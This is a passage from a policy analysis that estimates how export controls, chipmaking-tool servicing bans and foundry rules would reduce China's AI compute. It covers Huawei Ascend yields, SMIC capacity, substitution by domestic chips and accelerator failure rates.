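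If Chinese tools and better use of existing ones made up 10 to 40 per cent of the shortfall, total output of chips that need these machines would be 9 to 26 per cent lower in 2030. If Beijing then shielded AI chips from half to all of that loss, at the expense of other products, AI chip output would fall by 0 to 13 per cent, or up to 130,000 H100e per million. All these percentages are judgements, and a fall near the low end is more likely for a state that treats AI as a priority.

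Before 2029 the effect would be close to zero, partly because HBM is likely to limit Chinese accelerator production until about 2028. Controls on CXMT's tools could matter sooner, and the original bill named the machines that make HBM's vertical connections. But the estimate that such controls could deny 500,000 H100e in 2028 assumed they would hold CXMT's HBM capacity at its end-of-2026 level. A ban that began in late 2027, after CXMT had stockpiled enough tools for three years of growth, would deny only a small part of that. The HBM estimate already includes any such loss, so adding it here would count it twice.

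## Ending service for tools already in China

Cutting off service would affect machines that Chinese factories use today, so it could reduce chip output sooner than a ban on new machines would. But making AI chips takes so few lithography machines that China could probably keep enough running with stored parts and parts from other machines. A strict cut-off might deny China up to 200,000 H100e in 2028, while a lenient licensing system would deny it almost nothing.

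### What wears out

Servicing a tool means calibrating it, replacing consumables, repairing components, updating software and sending engineers when something goes wrong, according to the market research firm TrendForce. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to do this work.

The light source is one of the first parts of a lithography machine to wear out. An immersion machine gets its light from an excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet pulses by discharging electricity through a gas mixture. The discharges use up the gas and erode the electrodes. If we assume, roughly, that a laser fires 6,000 pulses a second for a third of the time and that its discharge chamber lasts 50 billion pulses, the chamber would need replacing after about nine and a half months.

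Etching and deposition tools need attention more often, because the plasma that etches a wafer also eats into the rings and linings around it.

*Lithography*, by an anonymous engineer, Lithos Graphien, says that immersion lithography machines can often run for months without maintenance, and much longer before they need a spare part. But if each of 343 machines needs a visit every three months, engineers have to make nearly four visits a day, which is consistent with Fortune's (2024) statement that the machines require constant maintenance.

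A machine that misses its calibration may keep running but print less accurately. The NXT:1980i, the most common immersion machine in China, can align one pattern with another to within 2.5 nanometres. Lithos Graphien explains that many past improvements in alignment came from software, through better corrections or extra measurements, so losing software support matters as well as losing parts. Poorer alignment first affects chips that need repeated exposures. In the earlier example of a process with 20 extra passes, if it raised the loss per pass from 2 to 4 per cent, the share of chips that survive would fall from 67 to 44 per cent, cutting the factory's output by a third even if every machine kept running.

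Uptime, the share of time a machine is able to work, falls mainly because repairs take longer. A machine that runs for 60 days between faults and takes one day to repair has an uptime of 98 per cent. If the repair takes three weeks because the factory has to find a part, uptime drops to 74 per cent.

### How many machines, and how much revenue

China received an estimated 343 immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026, including 270 NXT:1980is and 28 of two more accurate models. This is the best public count, made by the consultancy Centre for Technology & Statecraft and reported in WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). It is unclear how many of the machines still work. Chinese companies bought about 179 of the NXT:1980is in 2024 and 2025, so more than half of the fleet is only a few years old and should need fewer major repairs than older machines.

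Another figure, about 1,400 ASML machines, comes from a 2023 interview with the company's China head and includes measuring equipment as well as lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) presumed that fewer than 600 of the 1,400 were lithography machines, and those include older types that don't use immersion.

Estimates of ASML's service revenue in China usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+. That is at most $3 million to $4 million per immersion machine, since some of the revenue comes from servicing other equipment. Worldwide, ASML's service and upgrade division brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 per cent of sales (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

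### What the rules bar now

The US licence requirement has in practice stopped Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing tools in China's advanced factories. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a US licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they work for a foreign company. Within days of the rule's publication, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

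Other employees of ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service tools in China. Washington pressed the Dutch government in 2024 to end service for machines sold before its export controls took effect. Lithos Graphien noted that Dutch licences cover physical goods but not technical services, which made spare parts easier to restrict. Bloomberg reported that year that the Netherlands planned to let ASML's licences for some parts expire, but according to ChinaTalk's account of the MATCH Act, ASML can still service advanced machines.

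The MATCH Act would close this gap, though it is now uncertain how completely. In April, Senator Ricketts's office said the bill would ban servicing of the most essential tools anywhere in China, except in factories under American or allied control. Tom's Hardware described a separate provision under which BIS would by default refuse licences for service, spare parts and technical support at five Chinese companies. According to Faisal, negotiators had softened the servicing rules by 4 December, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission instead of being banned outright.

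That change may be smaller than it sounds, because the House committee's April text already relied on licences. Its effect would depend on how BIS reviewed applications. Presuming denial would be close to a ban, whereas case-by-case review could let most work continue. Faisal reported in November that some observers expect Washington to grant licences because a large fall in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide.

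### Fujian Jinhua and YMTC

Two Chinese memory makers have already lost American service, with very different results.

In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up accused of using trade secrets stolen from Micron, on the Entity List. American toolmakers' engineers left its new plant within days, and its Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, suspended their joint work. Jinhua was still preparing for mass production and needed outside engineers to get its tools working together. By early 2019 it was reportedly about to halt what production it had. Its recovery took years and remained modest. In 2024 The Information reported that it belonged to a Huawei-led group trying to make HBM.

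YMTC, which makes flash memory for phones and computer drives, was already producing in volume when the October 2022 controls began. KLA and Lam withdrew staff and suspended support within days, according to the Wall Street Journal. Over the following months, reports described job cuts and delays to a second plant, but the first plant kept running. State investors provided about $7 billion, and YMTC ordered more equipment from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura. In early 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found YMTC memory on sale with about 270 layers of cells, up from 232 at the time of the withdrawal.

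SMIC's existing lines look much more like YMTC's than Jinhua's. They have trained staff and working production methods, and their managers have had years to stockpile parts. But YMTC is an imperfect guide. It lost only American service, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could still send non-American engineers, and its flash memory depends less on precise lithography than SMIC's processors do. Neither case shows how well a large factory would run without ASML's service.

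New production lines are closer to Jinhua's position, even when an experienced company owns them. A lithography machine in storage can't make chips until engineers install and adjust it. Ending service could therefore reduce the value of tools China has stockpiled, which a ban on sales cannot do. The delay to YMTC's second plant fits this explanation.

### Keeping the machines running

Chinese factories would keep some of the engineers who service their tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most field staff locally, and ChinaTalk expects Chinese chipmakers to rehire them at higher salaries. But the harder repairs and maintenance sometimes need specialists from the Netherlands. TrendForce also doubts that outside repair firms could fully replace the manufacturers' precision components, software and process settings on the most advanced equipment.

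Parts are a bigger problem than people, although stockpiling can help a lot. Under the assumptions above, 20 lithography machines would use about 25 laser chambers a year. A five-year supply would be about 125 chambers, less than a third of the roughly 430 that the whole fleet would need every year. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacement lasers, and unauthorised sellers already trade in parts made from leaked designs. It is unclear whether the MATCH Act would stop Japan's Gigaphoton, one of the main laser suppliers, from delivering directly to Chinese factories.

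Chinese suppliers are further along in etching. A speaker in SemiWiki's *China’s hoard of chip-making tools* says that spare parts for Lam's etching machines also fit the Chinese copies. If the reverse is also true, parts made for the copies could keep Lam's machines running.

Factories can also strip some machines to repair others. Earlier estimates suggested that 5 to 20 immersion machines could print the processors for about 1.5 million H100e a year. If China began with 300 usable machines and half of those still working failed each year, it would take almost four years before fewer than 20 were left. If only 100 machines were available for making these processors, it would take just over two years. The calculation assumes that Beijing can make companies share machines and parts, and that other equipment lasts as long as the immersion machines. A shortage of Tokyo Electron's coating and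 developing machines, for example, could stop a line whose lithography machines still worked.

A ban on service would be easier to evade if sales continued. Chinese companies could buy new machines for older plants, at roughly €65 million a machine, and strip them for parts. Banning sales as well would prevent this.

### Is it the fastest way to reduce output?

ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the affected tools would stop working within a year. That seems unlikely for large factories with stored parts, especially when so many of the lithography machines are new. The House Select Committee on the CCP claims, more cautiously, that Chinese factories need the toolmakers in order to keep their lines "commercially competitive". But a government that wants chips for a stolen model can tolerate high costs and low yields that would ruin a business.

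Ending service would still work faster than refusing new lithography machines, which would have almost no effect before 2029. It would probably work more slowly than cutting off chipmaking chemicals that China cannot replace, because factories use those every day.

An estimate for 2028 has to consider processors and memory separately:

1. Processors. If a strict cut-off reduced China's advanced manufacturing capacity by 10 to 40 per cent and Beijing shielded AI chips from half to all of the loss, output of AI processors would fall by 0 to 20 per cent. These percentages are judgements.
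2. Memory. Suppose the cut-off began in November 2027, soon after the longest deadline in the House committee's bill, and stopped CXMT from adding HBM capacity for six months. On the growth path that SemiAnalysis expects, CXMT would start about 16 per cent fewer HBM wafers for accelerators finished in 2028. It could avoid some or all of that loss by converting ordinary memory lines.

Every accelerator needs both components, so the two losses should not be added. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make roughly 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM, and the losses imply a reduction of 0 to 200,000 from that total. The lower half of the range is more likely because Beijing would give AI chips priority. The memory loss also overlaps with the earlier estimate for restricting CXMT's tools.

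### The risk of helping Chinese toolmakers

Ending service could help ASML's Chinese competitors. @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with 30 years' experience, warns in *Lithography War* that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned toolmaker, would take over maintenance. It could then study the machines part by part and collect operating data that even the factories cannot see today. The engineer, who apparently also writes as Lithos Graphien, believes that ASML uses these data to improve its designs and that losing control of them would do permanent damage.

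By contrast, Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that continued American and allied servicing is speeding up China's progress in lithography. Chiu also thinks the new Chinese machines are not yet ready for production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports plans for about five of them in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's output of 130 a year. Twenty machines could make a great many AI chips if they performed as well as ASML's, but access to service data would not by itself give Aishengna lenses as good as those from Zeiss.

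The data risk is a reason for long-term caution, but it would matter little in the few months that a stolen model stays ahead. A more immediate problem is that the machines would become harder to track. According to Lithos Graphien, ASML keeps track of every one, which makes it hard for a Chinese company to run them in secret. If ASML's engineers left, foreign governments might no longer learn that a factory had moved machines from older products to AI chips. Governments could preserve some of this knowledge by licensing service at ordinary plants on condition that ASML report any machine that moved.

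### Signs of an effect

Prices would probably rise first, with Chinese buyers paying more for used lithography machines and laser components, perhaps even before a ban began. Rising prices alone would show only that factories were stockpiling, so officials would also need evidence that machines were standing idle for longer.

SMIC publishes its utilisation, the share of its capacity in use, every quarter, but the figure covers all its plants and could stay high even if the 7-nanometre lines ran poorly. Uptime records for individual machines would be much better evidence, but ASML would lose access to them once its engineers left. Governments would need to collect baseline uptime data before then.

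A fall in yield might show up in the chips being sold. Manufacturers can switch off faulty sections of a processor and sell it as a slower version, so more such versions of the Ascend would suggest that SMIC was producing more defects. A new design can also lower yield for a while, so a decline on a mature product would be stronger evidence that ending service had an effect.

If SMIC's machines were failing, longer waits for Huawei's accelerators would be the last sign to appear and the easiest to misread, because a shortage of HBM also causes longer waits. The waits would be evidence of failing machines only if Huawei had HBM to spare.

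## How much Chinese-made chips would replace

If controls were tightened further, Chinese factories would probably replace no more than a tenth of the lost imported or rented compute in the first year, and perhaps 10 to 30 per cent by the third. Chinese companies already want more Ascend accelerators than Huawei can make, so losing another source of chips would raise the Ascend's price more than its output.

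Domestic production counts as substitution only if the new measure causes it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100e of accelerators in 2026, but Huawei would make those with or without the measure, so they belong in C₀. If better enforcement stops 200,000 H100e of smuggled chips and Chinese factories respond by making 20,000 H100e more than they had planned, the net denial is 180,000 H100e. Subtracting Huawei's whole output instead would give −680,000 H100e, wrongly implying that the measure had increased China's compute.

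### From wafers to accelerators

A factory's output of accelerators follows from a short chain:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield.

The Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but only about 80 fit because the round edge wastes some space.

Public figures for yield, the share of dies that work, are old and inconsistent. DIGITIMES put the 910C's yield at 20 per cent in September 2024 and reported that Huawei had since doubled it and was aiming for 60. The investment bank Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30 per cent in May 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reported that CSIS's industry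 sources said roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging.

With a 40 per cent die yield, 1,000 wafers give:

1. 80,000 dies, of which 32,000 work.
2. 16,000 pairs of working dies.
3. 12,000 finished 910Cs after packaging losses.
4. About 9,200 H100e, at 0.77 each.

Each wafer therefore produces 12 accelerators. At a 20 per cent yield it would produce 6, and at 60 per cent 18.

The reported yields may already include packaging losses. DIGITIMES simultaneously reported yields of 50 per cent for the older 910B and 20 per cent for the 910C, which joins two 910B dies. If half the dies work and a factory pairs them without testing, a quarter of the pairs work, and an 80 per cent packaging yield reduces that to 20 per cent. Factories normally test dies first, so the match with the reported figure may be a coincidence. But if 40 per cent is the yield of finished chips, the third step counts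 packaging losses twice, and 1,000 wafers give 16,000 accelerators.

For now, memory limits Huawei's accelerator production more than SMIC's wafer supply does. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A quarter of the 2026 capacity would be enough for 2.2 million 910Cs a year, well above the 1.5 million accelerators of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make.

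Huawei has also made its dies smaller. The Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area).

A 40 per cent yield on the 910C's dies implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. A wafer holds about 143 of the Ascend 950's dies, and 58 per cent of them would work at that defect density. With the same packaging losses as the 910C, 1,000 wafers would make 31,000 Ascend 950s. These would provide about 15,600 H100e of compute, 70 per cent more than the same wafers would provide as 910Cs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed out that Huawei's 2026 chip would be less powerful than the one before it, but SMIC's factories would produce more compute per wafer with the new design.

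### Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's plans for the years to 2031. It estimated how many chips Huawei could make from each source of memory, multiplied each type by its speed in H100e, and did a similar calculation for Nvidia:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
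| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as fast, so Huawei produces roughly 25 times less compute.

The study also says that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. That figure understates what China can make by itself because it leaves out the 950PR, which has no HBM. Adding the planned 750,000 950PRs brings the 2026 figure to about 500,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

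Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, when Huawei might make 1 million with Chinese HBM. Its detailed model ends that year. Its rough, optimistic scenario for 2030 has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100e, assuming China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026. Making that many would take 64,000 to 96,000 advanced wafers a month at the Ascend 950's output per wafer. 3DTested's figure for SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027 falls within that range, so the supply of processors could well limit Huawei before it reached 18 million.

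The study doesn't forecast output for 2031 and gives only Huawei's own target for that year, which is to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by stacking two layers of processor circuits. SMIC would still be printing 5-nanometre-class transistors. Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding and plans to use it in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030. Stacking is harder for large AI chips than for phone chips because a defect in either layer can ruin the stack and the heat is more difficult to remove. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

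Huawei updated its plans shortly before the study came out. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of Ascend chips. Much of the gain comes from faster arithmetic on numbers only a few bits long. That would help a state run a stolen model compressed to four bits per parameter, but it would add less to an H100e count based on 8-bit speed.

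The ratio of Chinese chip output to Nvidia's matters most in a race to train better models. A state that has already stolen a model needs a certain amount of compute to run it, however many chips Nvidia makes. A million agents would need 200,000 H100e at 5 per cent utilisation, and Huawei's 880,000 H100e is more than four times that.

### What market shares leave out

Huawei looks much closer to Nvidia when measured by number of chips. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 per cent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. Alibaba's chip subsidiary had 7 per cent and Cambricon had 5 per cent. Reuters saw the IDC report, and 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives the details.

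IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted, and the compute depends almost entirely on that:

| If all the chips were | H100e |
|---|---|
| Huawei 950PRs | 290,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs | 440,000 |
| Nvidia workstation cards, at 0.3 each | 200,000 |
| Nvidia H200s | 678,000 |
| Nvidia B200s | 1.7 million |

Huawei could have supplied anywhere from a sixth as much compute as Nvidia to twice as much, depending on which chips Nvidia shipped. Very few of Nvidia's shipments can have been licensed H200s, since hardly any of those had arrived by July. If the shipments were all B200s, the total would be three times what trade data suggest smugglers will bring in during the whole year. Most were therefore probably weaker cards, and the two companies may have supplied roughly equal amounts of compute.

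*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers will have only 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026. This is a share of servers over a full year, so it need not match IDC's share of chips over half a year.

IDC's count supports Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. To reach that total, Huawei would have to make about 930,000 in the second half, 1.6 times the first-half figure. The ratio was about the same in 2025, when Huawei shipped just over 300,000 in the first half, by IDC's count, and made 800,000 in the year, by Epoch AI's.

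### Dies made abroad

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because many of the dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies that ended up with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the dies through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company, for about $500 million. With a quarter lost in packaging, 2 million dies are enough for 750,000 two-die 910Cs, or 580,000 H100e.

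Notebookcheck gives a higher figure, reporting that TSMC made dies for nearly 3 million Ascend chips. If that means 3 million dies, they would be just enough for all the 910Bs and 910Cs that Epoch AI counts from late 2024 to the end of 2026. SMIC certainly made some of the dies in those chips, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. The Ascend 950 is the first real test of whether SMIC can supply Huawei at this scale.

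BIS responded in January 2025. Some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and purpose to the factories that made them, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. The new rule therefore told foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

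- A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could attest that the chip was below the performance limit.
- The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and verify the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging firm could verify the number.

The usual limit was 30 billion transistors. At the density of SMIC's best process, that many would fill about 265 square millimetres, or two-thirds of the area of one Ascend 950 die.

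It was then unclear for a time whether foundries had to comply. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The chair of the House Select Committee on China complained that this left doubt about the foundry rule too, and urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also closed the two routes based on transistor counts to designers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in certain countries. These are Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. These designers now have to be approved or authorised. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering chips just below the limit from Korean or Taiwanese factories.

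This protection is already part of C₀. A shell company in a country that BIS did not list could still use the old routes, so extending the change to all designers would close that gap. It would also burden small, honest chip designers, which were the main users of those routes. The benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on whether anyone would repeat the Sophgo scheme. If there were a one-in-ten chance of another 2 million dies reaching Huawei, removing that chance would deny Huawei up to 58,000 H100e in expectation, and less if it had no memory for the dies.

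### Running and training models on Ascend

Leading Chinese models can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but there is little public evidence that developers train them on those chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Tao, 2026), reports that a free program for serving models on Ascend lists DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro as supported on several Huawei systems. That listing does not show how heavily companies use V4-Pro on those systems. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Ascend and Cambricon chips serve capable open-weight models, and that developers are beginning to train some models on Chinese chips.

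Chinese chips have worked less well for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The voice-technology company iFlytek did train a language model entirely on Chinese hardware in January 2024, reportedly the first such model. Nvidia still dominated frontier training in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A state that steals a model needs training less, at least at first, so Ascend's weakness in training protects the leading laboratories more than it hinders the use of a stolen model.

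Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips means replacing Nvidia's CUDA software with Huawei's CANN. Engineers have to express the model's layers in operations that CANN provides, write their own code for any it lacks, and divide the model among chips with different memory and links. The Ascend 910C also does not directly support the 8-bit floating-point format common on newer Nvidia chips. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead would double the memory needed, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would fill 32 910Cs instead of 16. The Ascend 950 supports the 8-bit format, and its new circuits make code written in CUDA's style easier to adapt.

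Software ported to Huawei's Ascend chips may work but still run slowly. Epoch AI cites a test in which one serving program got 1,920 tokens a second from each chip in an Nvidia rack and another got 9,228 from the same hardware. If a hurried port to Ascend fell as far short of the best possible one, the state would need nearly five times as many chips to do the same work as it would with the best port. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move training code, and it would surely do the same for a government project.

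### The cost of using more, weaker chips

The slower 910C uses more electricity than the B200 for the same work. By Epoch AI's specifications, a 910C draws about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. Supplying 100,000 H100e takes 130,000 910Cs, which draw 91 megawatts, or 40,000 B200s, which draw 40 megawatts. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $45 million a year before cooling. A state could easily afford that, and it is a tiny fraction of what smugglers charge for the same compute.

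Connecting the chips is harder. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks and provides about 300 H100e, compared with about 180 for an Nvidia rack of 72 B200s. But each 910C can send only 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, compared with 0.9 for a B200. The system also needs optical links between racks, which use more power and fail more often than copper.

Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, is supposed to connect 8,192 chips. Distant chips have to share links, so the system's speed will depend on how well the software keeps related work close together. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system fairly well because the chips running them exchange many small messages. Training puts more strain on the system, and each chip failure can interrupt a training run. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 130,000 chips would have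 71 failures a day, compared with 22 for a cluster of 40,000.

Weak chips can still be useful for training. According to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips half as fast as the H100, and China's main difficulty is making enough good dies.

### Does tightening speed up self-reliance?

Critics argue that controls help Chinese chipmakers, as they help Chinese toolmakers, by giving them customers. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Geopolitechs adds that once developers have built their work on Chinese software, they may not return to Nvidia even if sales resume. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, and Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Tao, expects a long halt to speed the move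 to domestic chips.

The opposing view is that China would pursue self-reliance regardless of US policy. China's 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness five years before the chip controls began. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator ordered large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

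The evidence favours the second view for the government and the first for companies. When Washington loosened its export rules in January 2026, Beijing kept most of Nvidia's H200s out, and Huawei's shipments still rose by up to 90 per cent over the previous year. But Chinese companies evidently buy Nvidia chips when they can. They ordered millions of Nvidia workstation cards, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia as soon as it was disappointed with Huawei's Ascend chips.

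Developers' choices matter mostly because of their effect on software. If more developers have to use Ascend, they will find its faults and help Huawei fix them, and the improvements will reach chips already in service. A 10 per cent gain in the real performance of one year's Ascend production would be worth as much as 88,000 new H100e. This is the most plausible way for tighter controls to backfire quickly, because it doesn't require making any more chips.

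Comparing Chinese developers that will keep rented Nvidia chips under BIS licences after February 2027 with those that will lose them could help settle the question. If only the second group moves its training to Ascend, the rule caused the move. If both groups do, pressure from Beijing or better Chinese chips are more likely causes. A jump in orders for advanced production lines soon after a new control would support the critics, but lines that SMIC and Huawei had already scheduled would not. SMIC's published capacity grew by about 10 per cent in the year to September 2026, but this figure does not help because it covers every kind of chip SMIC makes.

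### How much to deduct

A reasonable estimate is that Chinese-made chips would replace 0 to 10 per cent of the lost rented compute and smuggled chips in the first year. Turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months, which leaves little time to respond, and Huawei already has every reason to make as many as it can. By the third year, new factories, better software and more chips without HBM might raise the share to 10 to 30 per cent. Both ranges are judgements. If the loss were 200,000 H100e, Chinese production would replace up to 20,000 in the first year and 20,000 to 60,000 by the third.

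Restrictions on HBM need a different adjustment. If Huawei lost the HBM for 140,000 950DTs, it could put their processors into 950PRs, provided CXMT supplied the slower memory. China would lose almost no H100e, but the memory bandwidth of those chips would fall by 60 per cent. The H100e count would therefore understate the loss to a state running long agent tasks.

The estimates for chipmaking tools and their servicing need no further deduction because they already describe a change in Chinese output. They also account for Chinese tools, spare parts and Beijing's ability to prioritize AI chips.

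## How long each measure takes to work

Stolen weights usually keep their lead for four to eight months. In that time, only cutting off China's access to rented compute could take away much of the compute it already uses. Most other measures reduce the supply of new chips, and a large stock of working chips shrinks slowly even when supply falls sharply.

### Working chips and new supply

A state's working compute is what it installed earlier, minus the chips that have failed or that it has retired, plus new supply. Take the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted for the end of 2025, and assume that new supply adds 1 million H100e a year and no chips fail. A measure that removes a fraction f of new supply then lowers working compute after t years by

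f × I × t ÷ (S + I × t),

where S is the initial stock and I is the yearly supply. If the measure halves supply, China has 3.05 million H100e after six months instead of 3.3 million, or 8 per cent less. After two years it has 3.8 million instead of 4.8 million, which is 21 per cent less.

Few single measures could halve supply. Stopping 300,000 H100e of smuggled chips a year, the top of the range for better enforcement, would lower working compute by less than 5 per cent after six months.

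Cutting off rented compute would work faster than restricting new supply, because rented compute is part of the stock China already uses. If foreign operators switched off half of the 1.03 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count, China would lose 18 per cent of its compute at once. Halving new supply would take about 20 months to have the same effect.

### How long accelerators last

Chips wear out, though probably more slowly than some accounts suggest. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years, partly based on a remark attributed to an unnamed Google architect. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced that remark to an anonymous investor's post, which seems to quote a paid interview. Goedecke also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never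 retired a server running A100s, a type of Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU).

The best long-term records of GPU failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 of its GPUs installed before 2016, of which 4,220, or 22 per cent, failed. Many of them failed after about three and a half years. But Titan held about 19,200 GPUs at a time and used more than 30,000 in all, so its operators must have replaced at least 10,800, most of them without a recorded failure.

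Cooling greatly affected how long the GPUs lasted. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, shows that GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in. Goedecke infers from the Titan data that more than 95 per cent of the bottom GPUs lasted three years.

For newer chips, the usual figure is a failure rate of 9 per cent a year. It comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, attributed 148 of these to GPU failures and 72 to the GPUs' memory, and extrapolated to a full year:

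(148 + 72) ÷ 16,000 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent.

The data scientist David Bader gives the same figure in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), though he may be relying on the same data. The figure probably overstates permanent losses, because a GPU that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart.

Meta's more recent data point to a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server has eight GPUs, those faults amount to 3.3 per cent of GPUs a year. Including faults in devices connected to the server, some of which were GPUs, raises the rate to 5.2 per cent. Meta kept the rate low partly by aggressively removing misbehaving GPUs, which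 a state short of chips would be reluctant to do.

IBM's figures look much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites the company as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month. If IBM was counting failures of eight-GPU servers, at most 3 to 7.5 per cent of GPUs would fail each year, because other parts would cause some of the server failures.

To include failures in the example, let a constant share λ of working chips fail each year. Working compute after t years is then

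W(t) = S × e^(−λt) + (I ÷ λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

| Failure rate per year | Basis | H100e after two years | With supply halved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No failures | 4.80 million | 3.80 million | 21% |
| 4% | Meta's recent data | 4.51 million | 3.55 million | 21% |
| 9% | Llama 3 | 4.17 million | 3.25 million | 22% |
| 33% | Average life of three years | 2.90 million | 2.17 million | 25% |

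The loss after six months is about 8 per cent in every row. Chip failures reduce China's compute with or without the measure, so they hardly change the measure's proportional effect. At a 9 per cent failure rate, 84 per cent of the original chips would still be working after two years, even if all new supply stopped.

The result depends more on whether the 1 million H100e is new supply or net growth. If China's working compute grew by 1 million H100e in a year while 9 per cent of its chips failed, China must have installed about 1.25 million. Halving that supply would lower working compute by 25 per cent after two years, compared with 22 per cent if the 1 million is new supply.

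Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. One estimate in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* gives AI chips a physical life of five to ten years but an economic life of three to five. A state that can't buy replacements would keep its old chips running, so the physical life is the better guide to how long they would stay in use.

### Repairs and spare chips

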